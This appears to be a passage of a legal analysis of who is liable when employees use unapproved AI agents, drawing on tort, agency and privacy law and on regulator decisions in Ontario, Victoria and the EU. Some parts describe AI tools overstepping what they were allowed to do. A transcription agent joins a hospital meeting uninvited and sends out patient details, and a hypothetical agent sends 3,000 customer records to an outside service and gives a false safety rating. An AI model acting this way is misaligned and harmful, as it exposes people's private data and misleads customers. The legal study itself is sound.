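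Breaking company policy doesn't by itself mean the employee wronged the customer. The jury in *Lockhart* found Stinson negligent because of how he drove, and his lack of insurance didn't cause the accident. An employer may ban AI agents for reasons unrelated to customers, such as license fees. But if the policy warned that AI agents invent product information, the clerk's decision to ignore it would be good evidence of carelessness toward the customer.

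The gap is probably small at present. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thought it "highly likely" that whoever develops or deploys an AI system would be liable for what it does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Language models are widely known to state falsehoods sometimes, so a clerk who lets one answer customers without review will rarely look blameless. The gap could grow as the software improves. If an AI agent gave one wrong answer in 100,000, trusting it might be reasonable, and a customer harmed by that answer would have no careless person to sue.

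The taskforce said that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means on the customer. Under English law's strict liability regime for defective products, the victim need not prove carelessness, but the taskforce thought the regime would mainly cover AI built into physical products.

Some claims can succeed even if no employee was careless. One kind involves a non-delegable duty, which is a duty to protect someone that can't be discharged by giving the task to others. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's view that whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable when an AI system causes the harm the duty was meant to prevent, even if allowing the AI was not negligent. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is one example. If the false rating had gone to a mechanic on the company's own staff, who was then hurt using the product at work, the mechanic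 could rely on that duty, though an ordinary customer usually can't.

A buyer in the United States may have a claim for breach of warranty. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales that nearly every state has adopted, a seller's statement of fact about the goods becomes a warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain. The seller can be liable even if it was careful. But the statement has to be the seller's, so it again matters whether the clerk had authority. A rating sent long after the sale may also come too late to form part of the basis of the bargain.

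### Negligent supervision

The customer can also argue that the company was itself careless. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal that conducts an activity through a legal agent is liable for harm the legal agent's conduct causes if the principal was negligent in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the legal agent. The claim doesn't require the clerk to have acted within the scope of employment, so it can survive even if the clerk was acting privately.

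A claim that the company supervised the clerk carelessly may also fail if the clerk was blameless, because some American courts require proof that the supervised employee committed a tort. The customer would do better to argue that the company ran its mail system carelessly, since that claim concerns the company's own precautions rather than its control of the clerk.

What the company knew about this clerk would matter a great deal. Morrisons had disciplined Skelton over the white-powder incident before the leak, but the trial judge held that the incident did not by itself suggest he was unfit to handle personal data. The judge also found Morrisons' controls adequate in all but one respect and accepted that such measures could not fully guard against a rogue employee. Stinson, by contrast, had already been reprimanded for breaking the rule he broke on the day of the accident. If the company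 had already caught the clerk using an AI agent and had only repeated the policy, the customer would have a serious claim.

A company with no such warning is in a better position. Reasonable care might mean stopping staff from connecting unknown software to their mailboxes and checking occasionally for programs that got through. The company can't be expected to catch every AI agent, since even a detector built to find them can easily miss one that runs only now and then.

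### Who pays for the false rating

If the clerk's job included answering customers about products, the company would probably have to pay. The clerk gave the AI agent a mailbox of customers' questions and let it reply without checking its answers. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a person who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm to someone who reasonably acts on it. The person can be negligent in checking the information or in communicating it, and the second fits a clerk who never saw the message. For the reasons given in *Lockhart*, the ban would not take the reply outside the clerk's job.

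The company could still reduce the damages if the customer was partly at fault. The taskforce's example, as Mishcon de Reya describes it, is a driver who follows a route planned by AI despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. The company could make the same argument against a customer who saw a lower rating printed on the product but trusted the e-mail anyway.

The case is harder if the clerk dealt only with suppliers and was supposed to forward product questions to engineering. The clerk would then resemble Carberry, who should have fetched an engineer to move the bus. An English court that followed *Iqbal* could hold that judging product safety was never the clerk's job. The customer would reply that handling incoming mail was the clerk's job and that the AI agent handled it badly. Diplock's broad approach favors the customer, as does section 7.07, because the clerk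 set up the software to do the company's work. An American court would therefore be more likely than an English one to hold the company liable.

If the clerk had done everything reasonable and an unexpected update caused the agent to send the message, the company would not be vicariously liable in either country. To recover, the customer would have to rely on a warranty, show that the company itself was careless, or sue the developer.

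### The clerk's side business

Suppose instead that the clerk sells refurbished parts on weekends and has the AI agent run that business from the company's laptop. The agent gives a false safety rating to one of the clerk's buyers, who is hurt. The company would almost certainly not be vicariously liable. In *Lockhart*, the Privy Council quoted Lord Phillimore's earlier judgment that an employer is not responsible for an employee who uses the employer's time, premises or tools for the employee's own purposes. *Morrison* supports the same result, and so does section 7.07, because the clerk did not intend the weekend business to serve the company at all.

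But the AI agent may mix the two businesses. If it replies to a weekend buyer from the clerk's work address, with the company's name at the bottom, the buyer may invoke section 7.08 against the company. That claim would probably fail if the address and signature were the only signs of authority, because the company had done nothing to suggest that it backed the clerk's private sales.

The reverse mix-up is riskier for the company. Suppose the agent is answering one of the company's customers and copies a wrong rating from the clerk's weekend catalog. The mistake would count as part of the company's business, despite coming from the clerk's own catalog, because the clerk had put the software to work on company mail.

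A single message could also serve both businesses, for instance by answering a company customer's question and then offering one of the clerk's refurbished parts. Section 7.07 excludes conduct from the scope of employment only if the employee does not intend it to serve "any purpose of the employer", so a message sent with mixed motives can still be within that scope. The customer would need to prove what the clerk told the AI agent to do, and the best evidence may be in the clerk's private account with the provider.

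## The Ontario hospital and the Victorian child protection office: unapproved AI under privacy law

In the purchasing example, the clerk's AI agent also sends 3,000 customer records to an outside service. The customers could try to hold the company vicariously liable for the clerk's conduct. They may also be able to complain under privacy law that the company itself failed to protect their information. Regulators in Canada and Australia have each examined an organization after someone used AI software that the organization had not approved. Both cases involved information far more sensitive than a customer list.

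### The program that joined a hospital meeting

On 23 September 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital met online for hepatology rounds, where they discuss patients with liver disease. A transcription program called Otter.ai joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. It then e-mailed participants a summary and gave them access to the transcript, which is how the hospital found out about the recording. The transcript covered seven patients and included their names, diagnoses and treatment.

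The account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital dated 27 October. While he worked there, he had joined the meeting group under his personal e-mail address, against hospital policy. The organizer didn't take him off the invitation when he left, so it stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device. The program had access to that calendar and joined the meeting through the link it found there.

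Otter.ai counts as an AI agent here because it can check a calendar, join meetings and send out the results without further instructions. Teresa Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, points out that the physician's AI agent attended rounds that he no longer attended himself. He may have wanted only notes of his current meetings. The hospital described the recording as inadvertent.

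The hospital told the people on the 65-name recipient list to delete the e-mail. Fifty-three confirmed that they had deleted it or had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital, so the physician may not have been the only outdated name on the list. The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. In December the hospital wrote to five of the seven patients, as the other two had died.

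### What the commissioner's office asked for

An analyst at the commissioner's office made eight recommendations and asked for an update by 27 January 2026. The letter contains no order, no penalty and no express finding that the hospital broke the law, so it is a weak precedent.

The analyst criticized the hospital for relying on the physician to contact Otter.ai. The hospital was responsible for the patients' information and should have requested the deletion itself. The other recommendations included:

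- deleting the e-mail from the hospital accounts of the 12 people who had left
- telling staff to use only hospital-approved devices for work
- auditing how the hospital removes access when staff leave
- making the host of any online meeting about patients admit each participant from a virtual "lobby"
- warning staff that a privacy breach can lead to monetary penalties.

The hospital had already blocked Otter.ai and similar tools on its premises, but that probably wouldn't have prevented this breach, because the physician had installed the program on a personal device and no longer worked at the hospital. A meeting lobby would have given the host a chance to notice an unfamiliar participant. The hospital had also rewritten its privacy training, which did not mention AI tools when the physician completed it in 2021 and 2022.

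DWW's *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians* reports that in January 2026 the commissioner's office published guidance to support the responsible use of transcription software in health care.

### Agents under Ontario's health privacy act

Ontario's *Personal Health Information Protection Act, 2004* (PHIPA) places most of its duties on a "health information custodian", such as a hospital. In PHIPA, "agent" means a person who, with the custodian's authorization, handles personal health information for the custodian's purposes, "whether or not the agent has the authority to bind the custodian". A receptionist who books appointments can therefore be a PHIPA agent without any power to sign contracts for the hospital.

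Software can't be an agent under PHIPA, because the definition requires a person. The company behind a transcription program could be an agent, but only if the custodian had authorized the company to act.

Section 17 lets a custodian permit its agents to handle information that they need for their duties, and attach conditions to that permission. The custodian must take reasonable steps to keep them within it. The custodian must also "remain responsible" for the information they handle, even if it took every reasonable step and they still went beyond their permission. If a nurse on the staff connected a forbidden AI agent to patients' files, the ban would not relieve the hospital of responsibility. Section 17 doesn't specify what the hospital would then have to pay or do.

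The commissioner had already taken a similar view before the legislature added that wording in 2016. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Order HO-013* (2014) concerned two clerks at the Rouge Valley Health System who misused new mothers' contact details to sell education savings plans. One admitted selling the details of about 400 patients over nine months for roughly $600. The hospital couldn't tell exactly whose records the clerks had looked at, so it notified more than 14,000 people.

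The hospital argued that the clerks were not its agents when they did this, because they were acting for themselves. The commissioner disagreed and held that the definition refers to a person's usual duties, not to the particular act under investigation. Otherwise people would keep switching in and out of being agents during the day. The commissioner also noted that the clerks could reach the records only because of their jobs, and that the hospital was best placed to reduce the risk. The commissioner found that the hospital had failed to protect the information, partly because its system could not produce a full record of who had viewed what.

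An English court would treat the same clerks differently if the patients claimed that the hospital was vicariously liable. In *Morrison*, the UK Supreme Court thought it highly material that Skelton leaked the payroll data for personal reasons. Under PHIPA, the hospital remains responsible for the information even if an employee acts for private reasons.

### Why the departed physician was different

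By September 2024 the physician no longer handled information for the hospital, so he was probably not its PHIPA agent. The best argument that he still was comes from a 2020 decision by the Ontario commissioner's office, described in SBA Lawyers' *PHIPA & Privacy* (2020). A clinic's former employee had kept e-mails containing patients' medication lists, and the office held that a PHIPA agent's duties continue after the job ends. But she had obtained those e-mails while she worked at the clinic, whereas the physician's software collected new information more than a year after he left. The decision also led to an order against her but none against the clinic.

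The hospital also had its own duty of security under section 12 of PHIPA, which requires a custodian to take reasonable steps to protect health information against theft, loss and unauthorized use or disclosure. The commissioner's letter does not cite the section, but it describes the personal e-mail address and the old invitation as security gaps, and its recommendations are mostly about closing such gaps.

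A patient could also argue that the meeting's organizer, presumably a PHIPA agent, made the discussion available to an outsider by leaving a former colleague on the invitation. The hospital would then be responsible for that mistake under section 17. The analyst didn't need this argument to recommend changes.

The hospital's position would have been worse if the physician had still worked there. It would have had the same duty of security, and it would also have remained responsible for information he handled as its PHIPA agent, even though it had never approved the software.

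### A court report written with ChatGPT

The Australian case began in about September 2023, when a child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court, which relies on such reports to decide whether a child needs protection. The young child's parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against the child. According to *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, 2024), the draft said that the father had used a doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" it cited as evidence of how well the parents cared for the child.

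A team manager approved the report. About a week later, a lawyer for the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing noticed its unusual language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and filed a new one. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. Neither the department nor OVIC could check, because the department's logs recorded who had visited the website but not what they had typed. OVIC decided that the worker had probably entered names, because colleagues had indicated that the worker showed them how to use the tool with clients' names, and because someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed every name and put it back afterward. OVIC added that removing names may not be enough, because other details can still identify a person. Scassa makes a similar point about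 Ontario's rules.

The department then tried to find out how widely its staff used ChatGPT. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the website between July and December 2023. The department's chief information officer emailed them to ask what they had used it for, and ten replied. Senior staff also reviewed 796 cases from the worker's unit and found signs of ChatGPT in 100, although they sometimes disagreed about whether ChatGPT had written a passage or a person had written it poorly.

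The worker used ChatGPT only to produce text, so the case did not involve an AI agent. The worker chose what to enter and what to put in the report. An employee who connects an AI agent to a case database makes fewer of these choices, because the agent can retrieve a file and send it to an outside provider without anyone copying and pasting it.

### A policy was not enough

OVIC applied two of Victoria's Information Privacy Principles. Principle 3.1 requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, complete and up to date, and Principle 4.1 requires reasonable steps to protect it from misuse, loss and unauthorized access or disclosure. Which steps are reasonable depends on the amount and sensitivity of the information, the harm an error or leak could do, and how foreseeable the risk was.

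The department pointed out that the worker had broken several provisions of its policy on acceptable use of technology. It also had a code of conduct and online training in privacy and security, and in May 2023 it had held three sessions that warned managers about AI. OVIC still found that the department had breached both principles, and classed the breaches as serious. The policy and training were too general to teach staff whether or how to use ChatGPT, and the sessions had not reached ordinary staff. The department had no specific rules on such tools and had not blocked any of them.

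Unlike the department, the company in the purchasing example had banned AI agents outright, and it could argue that it therefore did better. But OVIC also considered guidance that the department issued in October 2023, after the worker had drafted the report. The guidance told staff not to enter personal information into public AI tools and not to use them for child protection queries. OVIC thought the content broadly suitable but held that in child protection the risks were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone". The department still could not see what its staff were entering, and although it could block websites, it had not blocked AI tools.

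OVIC therefore issued a compliance notice on 3 September 2024. The department had to ban child protection staff from using external AI text tools at work, block 15 named tools including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and check regularly for new ones to block. It also had to stop those staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. The ban did not cover the department's other employees. Failing to comply with such a notice is a criminal offense.

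The department accepted that it had breached both principles but called the episode an isolated incident. The notice required the blocks to stay in place until 5 November 2026 but set no end date for the instruction to staff. OVIC allowed the department to apply for changes if its controls or the technology improved.

### The June 2026 guidance

Victoria's current guidance is broader than the compliance notice in some ways and narrower in others. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) says that public bodies across the state should ensure that staff and contractors do not enter personal information into publicly available AI tools, and that doing so will likely breach the privacy principles. Its examples of these tools include the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Otter (the program from the Ontario meeting). Staff may enter other government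 information only if it is already public or approved for release.

The guidance does not ban the tools altogether, and OVIC has separate guidance for products that an organization buys and runs in a secure environment. The June 2026 version clarified that public bodies should not use publicly available tools to make decisions about people or to carry out assessments that may affect them. One example is an employee who lets a tool evaluate a prisoner for parole and passes on its recommendation without checking it.

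OVIC also expects public bodies to assess the security risks before they use a tool, train their staff, keep reviewing their controls, and notify OVIC if personal information has gone into a public tool. Notifying OVIC is difficult when an employee has installed an AI agent in secret. The guidance is mostly about information that a person "enters", which fits a chatbot better than software that reads a mailbox by itself. But the reason for the rule applies to both, because the information still reaches a company that may keep it and use it for its own purposes.

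### Precautions and authority

The Ontario and Victorian regulators asked what each organization had done to prevent the use of the software, and what it did once it found out. The hospital had never approved Otter.ai, and the department called the use of ChatGPT unauthorized. A lack of authority can defeat a contract claim, but it did not end these inquiries, and neither regulator asked whether anyone had actual or apparent authority to use the software.

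OVIC came closest to the question of attribution when it noted that the worker's use of ChatGPT might have breached other principles, including the limits on disclosing personal information, but it did not decide the point. It found the department in breach because the department's own precautions were inadequate, so it did not have to decide whether the worker's disclosure also counted as the department's.

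The US health privacy rules, by contrast, expressly use agency law. Under section 160.402(c), in the eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* (2006), a hospital or other covered body is liable for a civil penalty if its agent, including a member of its workforce, breaks the rules while "acting within the scope of the agency". The US health department explained in the Federal Register's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013) that conduct is generally within that scope even if the agent disregarded a specific instruction, but not if the agent acted solely for their own benefit. The department was writing about outside contractors, but the regulation applies the same test to staff. A nurse who uses a forbidden AI agent to summarize patients' notes would therefore probably expose the hospital to a penalty, while one who sells the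 notes might not, unless the hospital's own safeguards were also at fault. The hospital can avoid the penalty if it was not willfully neglectful and corrects the violation within 30 days, or longer if the department allows. That period starts when the hospital knew of the violation or would have known with reasonable diligence, so it can start before anyone finds the software.

### The 3,000 customer records

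Neither law would apply to the company in the purchasing example, because it is neither an Ontario hospital nor a Victorian public body. European customers would have to rely on the GDPR, which has its own rules on proof and compensation. But if the company owed a similar duty to take reasonable steps, the result would depend largely on what the records contained and what the company had done to enforce its ban.

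If the records held only business addresses and order histories, a written ban, some training and basic database controls might be enough. If they held bank details or medical information, a regulator following OVIC's approach would expect technical barriers as well. Because the company had banned AI agents, it would find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. It would also have to explain why a purchasing clerk could export 3,000 customer records.

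Under the approach that the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario recommended to the hospital, the company should ask the outside service directly to delete the records rather than leave this to the clerk. To do that, it would need to know which service received them, and the clerk may be the only person who knows.

The customers might not receive any money from a finding against the company. The Ontario letter and the Victorian notice required or recommended better precautions, but neither provided for payments to the patients or the family.

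## Energa-Obrót and the European rulings: how strict is data-protection liability?

In 2021, salespeople went door to door in Poland offering contract changes to customers of the energy company Energa-Obrót. They worked for the company's business partners and discussed the job with each other on WhatsApp, which Energa-Obrót had not authorized. Poland's data-protection authority, UODO, published its decision on the case on 22 June 2026. UODO applied the GDPR, which would also protect the 3,000 customers in the purchasing example if they were in Europe.

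### Customers' contracts on a private phone

Energa-Obrót discovered the data breach by accident. According to UODO's *Use of unauthorised data processing tools led to a personal data breach* (2026), a former salesman asked the company to help him recover unpaid wages from his old employer. During the conversation, the company learned that he and his colleagues used WhatsApp for work and that he had photographs and scans of customers' contracts on his own phone. The company investigated, counted at least 15 affected people and reported the breach.

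Under the GDPR, Energa-Obrót was the controller and its business partners were processors, meaning that they handled personal data on its behalf. UODO reprimanded Energa-Obrót for failing to take appropriate security measures and to check properly that the processor could protect the data. It also reprimanded the processors. The only fine, 10,145 zloty (roughly €2,400), went to the partner that had let its staff use WhatsApp. That partner had tried to play down its role and shift the blame.

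Energa-Obrót received a reprimand even though it had not approved the app and did not employ the salespeople. A company whose own clerk installs an AI agent has less of an excuse, because it supervises the clerk directly. It might still avoid a fine, since UODO fined only the business that had permitted the app. But the known breach in this case was small, and a leak of 3,000 records might lead to a harsher decision.

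### A supervisor's screenshots and a copied database

A Belgian employer had taken far more precautions and still received a warning. A student worker resigned by WhatsApp, and her supervisor posted screenshots of their private messages, including her full name, in a group chat with colleagues. The employer had a code of conduct, a data-protection policy with do's and don'ts, and compulsory annual GDPR training, according to *The use of work-related chat groups*, the law firm Claeys & Engels' account of decision 10/2026 of 27 January 2026. The Belgian data-protection authority held that the employer remained responsible as controller because employees process data under the employer's authority and supervision. It added that the infringement might show that the precautions were inadequate, and noted that the employer had no specific policy for operational managers.

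That reasoning comes close to treating the leak as proof of poor precautions, because after almost any leak an authority can think of a more specific policy the employer should have had. But the decision was only a preliminary assessment, and the employer's main obligation was to write a policy for managers.

France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, rejected a company's plea that it had not known what its staff were doing. The company, Mobius Solutions, is an Israeli marketing-technology firm that trades as Optimove and had analyzed users' data for the music-streaming service Deezer. Optimove should have deleted the data when their contract ended in December 2020, but it still had a copy covering more than 46 million users. In late 2022, Deezer reported that its users' data had appeared on the dark web.

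Optimove said that three employees had made the copy without its knowledge. According to the CNIL's *Data breach* (2025), the CNIL held the company responsible because the copy was on one of its own systems, alongside other customers' data. It fined Optimove €1 million. PPC Land reports that the CNIL also found clear negligence, because Optimove had a duty to check what employees under its supervision were doing. Optimove had also argued that the copying might have been part of its work for Deezer, which weakened its defence by making the CNIL suspect that the company had acted deliberately.

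The employees had apparently copied the data to improve Optimove's service. The clerk likewise installed the AI agent to do the company's work, so the company could expect a similar answer if it pleaded ignorance. Unlike Optimove, though, the company could argue that it cannot inspect the server to which the AI agent sent the records. Optimove's copy stayed on Optimove's own system for more than four years, where an inspection could have found it. This difference would help to explain why the company did not find the copy, but not why its systems let the records out.

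### The bank employee who looked up 3,573 customers

The employee in the Italian case was not trying to help the employer. Between February 2022 and April 2024, an employee at an agribusiness branch of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank, looked up the banking data of 3,573 customers without a work-related reason. Those customers included the employee's mother and 34 national politicians, according to PPC Land's *Italy's Garante fines Intesa Sanpaolo €31.8M* (2026). The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, fined the bank €31.8 million in March 2026. Reuters' *Italy data protection agency fines Intesa Sanpaolo $36 million over data breach* (2026) quotes the Garante's statement that the searches "went undetected by the bank's internal control systems".

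According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the bank argued that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. That is correct as a general rule, and the EU's highest court had said so in 2023 in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency. The bank also argued that it was hard to distinguish an authorized employee's misuse from ordinary work. The Garante replied that this difficulty increased the bank's responsibility, because it should have anticipated the risk.

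Intesa let such employees search its entire customer base. According to datenschutz notizen's *The Italian DPA's fine against Intesa Sanpaolo*, the Garante accepted this as a legitimate business decision but held that the bank needed controls to match. For example, the bank could have required approval before an employee opened an account outside their own portfolio. Its alerts mostly counted queries and did not check whether an employee had a reason to see a particular customer. The employee in this case made 6,637 queries over 460 working days, about 14 a day.

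An AI agent that works through a clerk's login creates the same problem, because its queries look like the clerk's. An alert that counts queries should catch an agent that copies 3,000 records in a minute, but it might never catch one that opens 15 records a day while answering mail. Under the Garante's approach, the company would need some way to notice that a purchasing clerk's account was opening customer records unrelated to purchasing.

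The size of the fine is a poor guide for other companies, because the Garante had acted against Intesa over related matters three times before and also punished the bank for how it reported the breach. According to an earlier order in the case (Garante, 2024), the bank's privacy staff had analyzed the employee's queries in February 2024. An internal audit counted 3,572 affected customers in May, but in July the bank told the Garante about only nine customers.

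An employee's private motives were highly material in *Morrison*, where the supermarket avoided vicarious liability for the employee's vendetta. Such motives did not protect Intesa, because the Garante fined the bank for failings in its own controls and reporting.

### Damages when an employee disobeys

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation if an infringement caused them damage, whether financial or not. A controller can avoid paying only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for what caused the damage. The company in the purchasing example would want to argue that the clerk was responsible for disobeying its ban on AI agents.

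The leading ruling on that argument is *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what the GDPR means. A self-employed lawyer was a customer of juris, a German company that runs a legal database. In November 2018 he objected to its use of his data for marketing, except for some newsletters he still wanted, but juris sent him advertising leaflets in January and May 2019. When he sued, the company said that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might not have followed its instructions.

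The court read two articles together. Article 29 allows employees to process personal data only on the controller's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. Article 32(4) requires the controller to take steps to ensure that employees follow this rule. The controller is therefore responsible for making sure that staff follow its instructions, and it can't avoid liability simply by showing that an employee ignored one.

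To use the exemption, the controller has to prove that no breach of its own duties under Articles 5, 24 and 32 caused the damage. Article 24 requires appropriate measures to ensure and demonstrate compliance with the GDPR. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the cost and the available technology. The company's written ban would be evidence of one such measure, but the company would still have to show that it had done enough to enforce the ban.

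Article 5 could make the exemption very narrow, because it requires all processing to be lawful. If the clerk's transfer of 3,000 records counts as the company's own processing and had no legal basis, the company has breached Article 5 and may be unable to use the exemption, however good its security was. But the court also called Article 82 a "fault-based regime", which is hard to reconcile with holding even the most careful employer liable. It did not have to resolve this, because the German court had asked only whether blaming an employee was enough for the exemption.

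The ruling may also leave controllers a defence when an employee acts entirely for themselves. Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) suggests that a controller could at most argue that the employee acted outside their duties and on their own account, an argument that did not arise in the case. That argument would not cover a clerk who installed an AI agent to order the company's parts.

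Each customer must also prove that the infringement caused them actual damage, because an infringement alone does not entitle them to money. Even a brief loss of control over personal data can be enough, however slight the damage, provided that the person really suffered it. Compensation covers only that damage, so a court can't award more because the company behaved badly.

### Fines and what management knew

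The CJEU set out different rules for fines in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). In 2019 the Berlin authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, a large landlord, about €14.4 million for failing to ensure that it regularly erased old tenant data. A Berlin court closed the case, holding that German law allowed such a fine only if one of the company's representatives or senior bodies had committed the offense.

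The CJEU held that national law could not require an authority to identify the individual who broke the rules before fining a company. The company is liable for infringements by its directors and managers, and by anyone else acting in the course of its business and on its behalf.

The authority must still show that the infringement was intentional or negligent. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines* (Pingen, 2024) explains that this requirement applies even if someone below management committed the infringement. A summary of the ruling published by IEU Monitoring adds that a controller is at fault if it "could not have been unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct". Management need not have known about the infringement.

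If a clerk's carelessness counts as the company's, that test is easy to meet. A clerk who has read the ban and then gives an AI agent access to the customer database can hardly claim not to have known that this might be wrong. The company would reply that someone using forbidden software is not acting on its behalf. *Deutsche Wohnen* doesn't resolve that objection, because the case concerned a company's own filing system. But an authority could avoid the dispute by relying on the company's negligence in enforcing its ban, much as the Garante relied on Intesa's weak controls.

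The rule for processors is more lenient. Under a companion ruling from the same day, a controller is responsible only for processing that its processor carries out in line with the controller's instructions and purposes, according to Mondaq's *GDPR and administrative fines*. A contractor that uses the data for its own ends becomes a controller and is responsible for that use itself. A company may therefore avoid a fine over a disobedient contractor more easily than it can avoid damages over a disobedient employee. Even so, Energa-Obrót received its reprimand partly because it had not properly checked a contractor.

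### When the employee becomes the controller

An employee can become a controller too. In its Guidelines 07/2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, presumes that employees who process data as part of an organization's activities do so under its control. In the exceptional case where an employee exceeds their authority and uses the data for their own purposes, the employee is the controller for that use and bears the resulting liability. The organization must still have had adequate safeguards against such misuse.

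If the clerk copies the customer list into the AI agent to advertise refurbished parts that the clerk sells on weekends, the clerk becomes the controller of that processing. If the AI agent instead reads the list while working through the clerk's purchasing mail, the company remains the controller because the processing still serves the company's purpose.

The company could argue that a controller decides both the purpose and the means of processing, and that the clerk chose the means. Under the guidelines, the choice of particular software is a practical detail that a controller can leave to others. The choice of who receives the data is essential, however, and the clerk's AI agent did send the records to a new recipient. This gives the company an argument, but probably a weak one, because the guidelines on employees emphasize private purposes and the clerk had none.

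If the outside service only stores the records so that the AI agent can work, it looks like a processor, but it lacks the contract that the GDPR requires. If it uses the records to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use. The company might not be liable for the training, but it would still be responsible for letting the records reach the service.

### Presumed fault

The GDPR does not quite impose strict liability, which means liability without fault. A fine requires intent or negligence. In a claim for damages, the controller is presumed responsible unless it proves otherwise. Lewis Silkin likewise reads the Intesa decision as requiring a company to show that it assessed the risk and chose suitable controls, not that it prevented every breach.

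"Presumed fault" is a better name than "strict liability", at least for damages. Data-protection law is still stricter than tort law when the clerk carefully tested an AI agent and an unexpected update made it act on its own. If the agent then sends a false safety rating, vicarious liability fails because the clerk did nothing wrong. If it sends 3,000 customer records to an outside service, the customers do not have to prove that anyone was careless, and the company has to prove that its own failures did not cause the damage.

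The exemption might protect a company that had blocked unknown software, limited the clerk to a few records at a time and checked for unusual access. If the clerk then spent weeks photographing the screen with a private phone to feed the pictures to an AI agent on that phone, the company could fairly argue that no reasonable measure would have stopped this. It would win unless a court adopted the broad reading of Article 5.

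In practice, reprimands and warnings can come closest to strict liability. *Deutsche Wohnen* requires fault for fines, but the Belgian employer received a warning despite extensive training, partly because the authority inferred from the infringement that the training might have been inadequate. A reprimand harms a company less than a fine does, so an authority has less reason to examine how careful the company was.

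Every organization in these four cases had a finding against it, but this is not a fair sample, because authorities tend to publicize cases in which they found something wrong. PPC Land notes that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

### Is the employer a "deployer"?

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines a "deployer" as a person or organization "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. The Act doesn't address what happens when an employee uses a system that the employer has forbidden.

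The argument for treating the company as the deployer is that companies act through their staff. The clerk used the AI agent to do the company's purchasing, so the exception for personal use does not apply. If the company is not the deployer, the clerk presumably is, and a clerk would struggle to carry out the Act's duties, which were written mainly for organizations.

The AI Act's wording, however, favors the company. Article 29 of the GDPR refers to a person who acts under the controller's authority, and a clerk who breaks a rule is still under the employer's authority. The AI Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, and a company has no real authority over an AI agent that it banned and doesn't know is running. The company is therefore probably not a deployer at first, but it probably becomes one once a manager discovers the agent and lets the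 clerk keep using it.

Whether the company is a deployer would matter most if the AI agent did something the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, because deployers then have duties that include human oversight. Ordering parts is unlikely to be high-risk. The Act also gives the 3,000 customers no right to damages, so they would rely on the GDPR either way.

### The 3,000 customer records

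The closest confirmed incidents involve chatbots. The Dutch data-protection authority, which also warned about OpenClaw, has received reports of employees who entered personal data into chatbots on their own initiative. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an employee of a telecoms company entered a file that included customers' addresses. Another employee, at a medical practice, entered patients' medical data, contrary to what had been agreed there. The authority treats such incidents as possible data breaches. Some software vendors' blogs describe fines over AI agents, but no regulator's page confirms them.

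The company in the purchasing example can fall under the GDPR even if it has no office in Europe. Optimove had none, but the CNIL still had jurisdiction because Optimove's work involved monitoring how people in the EU behaved. Selling goods to people in the EU can also bring a company under the GDPR. The GDPR protects only people, so it would cover a record that names the buyer at a business, but not one that contains only the business's name and order history.

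If the GDPR applies, the company is the controller of the customer records that the clerk's AI agent sent out without the company's instructions. The ban doesn't excuse the company from paying damages. It would have to prove that its security was adequate, and it would probably fail if a purchasing clerk could open the whole customer database and connect outside software to it. The company could best defend itself by disputing the damage, because some customers may have suffered none. National courts decide how much to award. If each of the 3,000 customers proved damage worth €100, the total would be €300,000, far more than the AI agent spent on parts.

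An authority could also fine the company if it found negligence. The maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 32, and twice those figures for breaching Article 5. The amount would depend on factors such as how sensitive the data were, how long the problem lasted and how well the company cooperated. A company with no earlier violations that lost ordinary contact details and reported the breach promptly could reasonably hope for a reprimand or a small fine. If the records held bank details and the company had known for months that staff were using AI agents, it should expect a larger fine.

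The company has more control over what it does after discovering the transfer. It generally has to notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to customers is high, it must also tell them. The company may not yet know what the AI agent sent, especially if the only log is in the clerk's private account. The GDPR allows it to report in stages, so it can give the authority a provisional number of affected customers and correct it later. Intesa instead reported nine customers and marked its notification as complete.

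If the AI agent had sent the records for the clerk's weekend business, the customers could sue the clerk as the controller of that use. The company would have a better defense to damages than if the AI agent had been doing the company's purchasing. But the data-protection authority could still fine the company for leaving the database open to the clerk, as the Garante fined Intesa over an employee's private searches.

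## Scholarly proposals for applying agency law to AI agents

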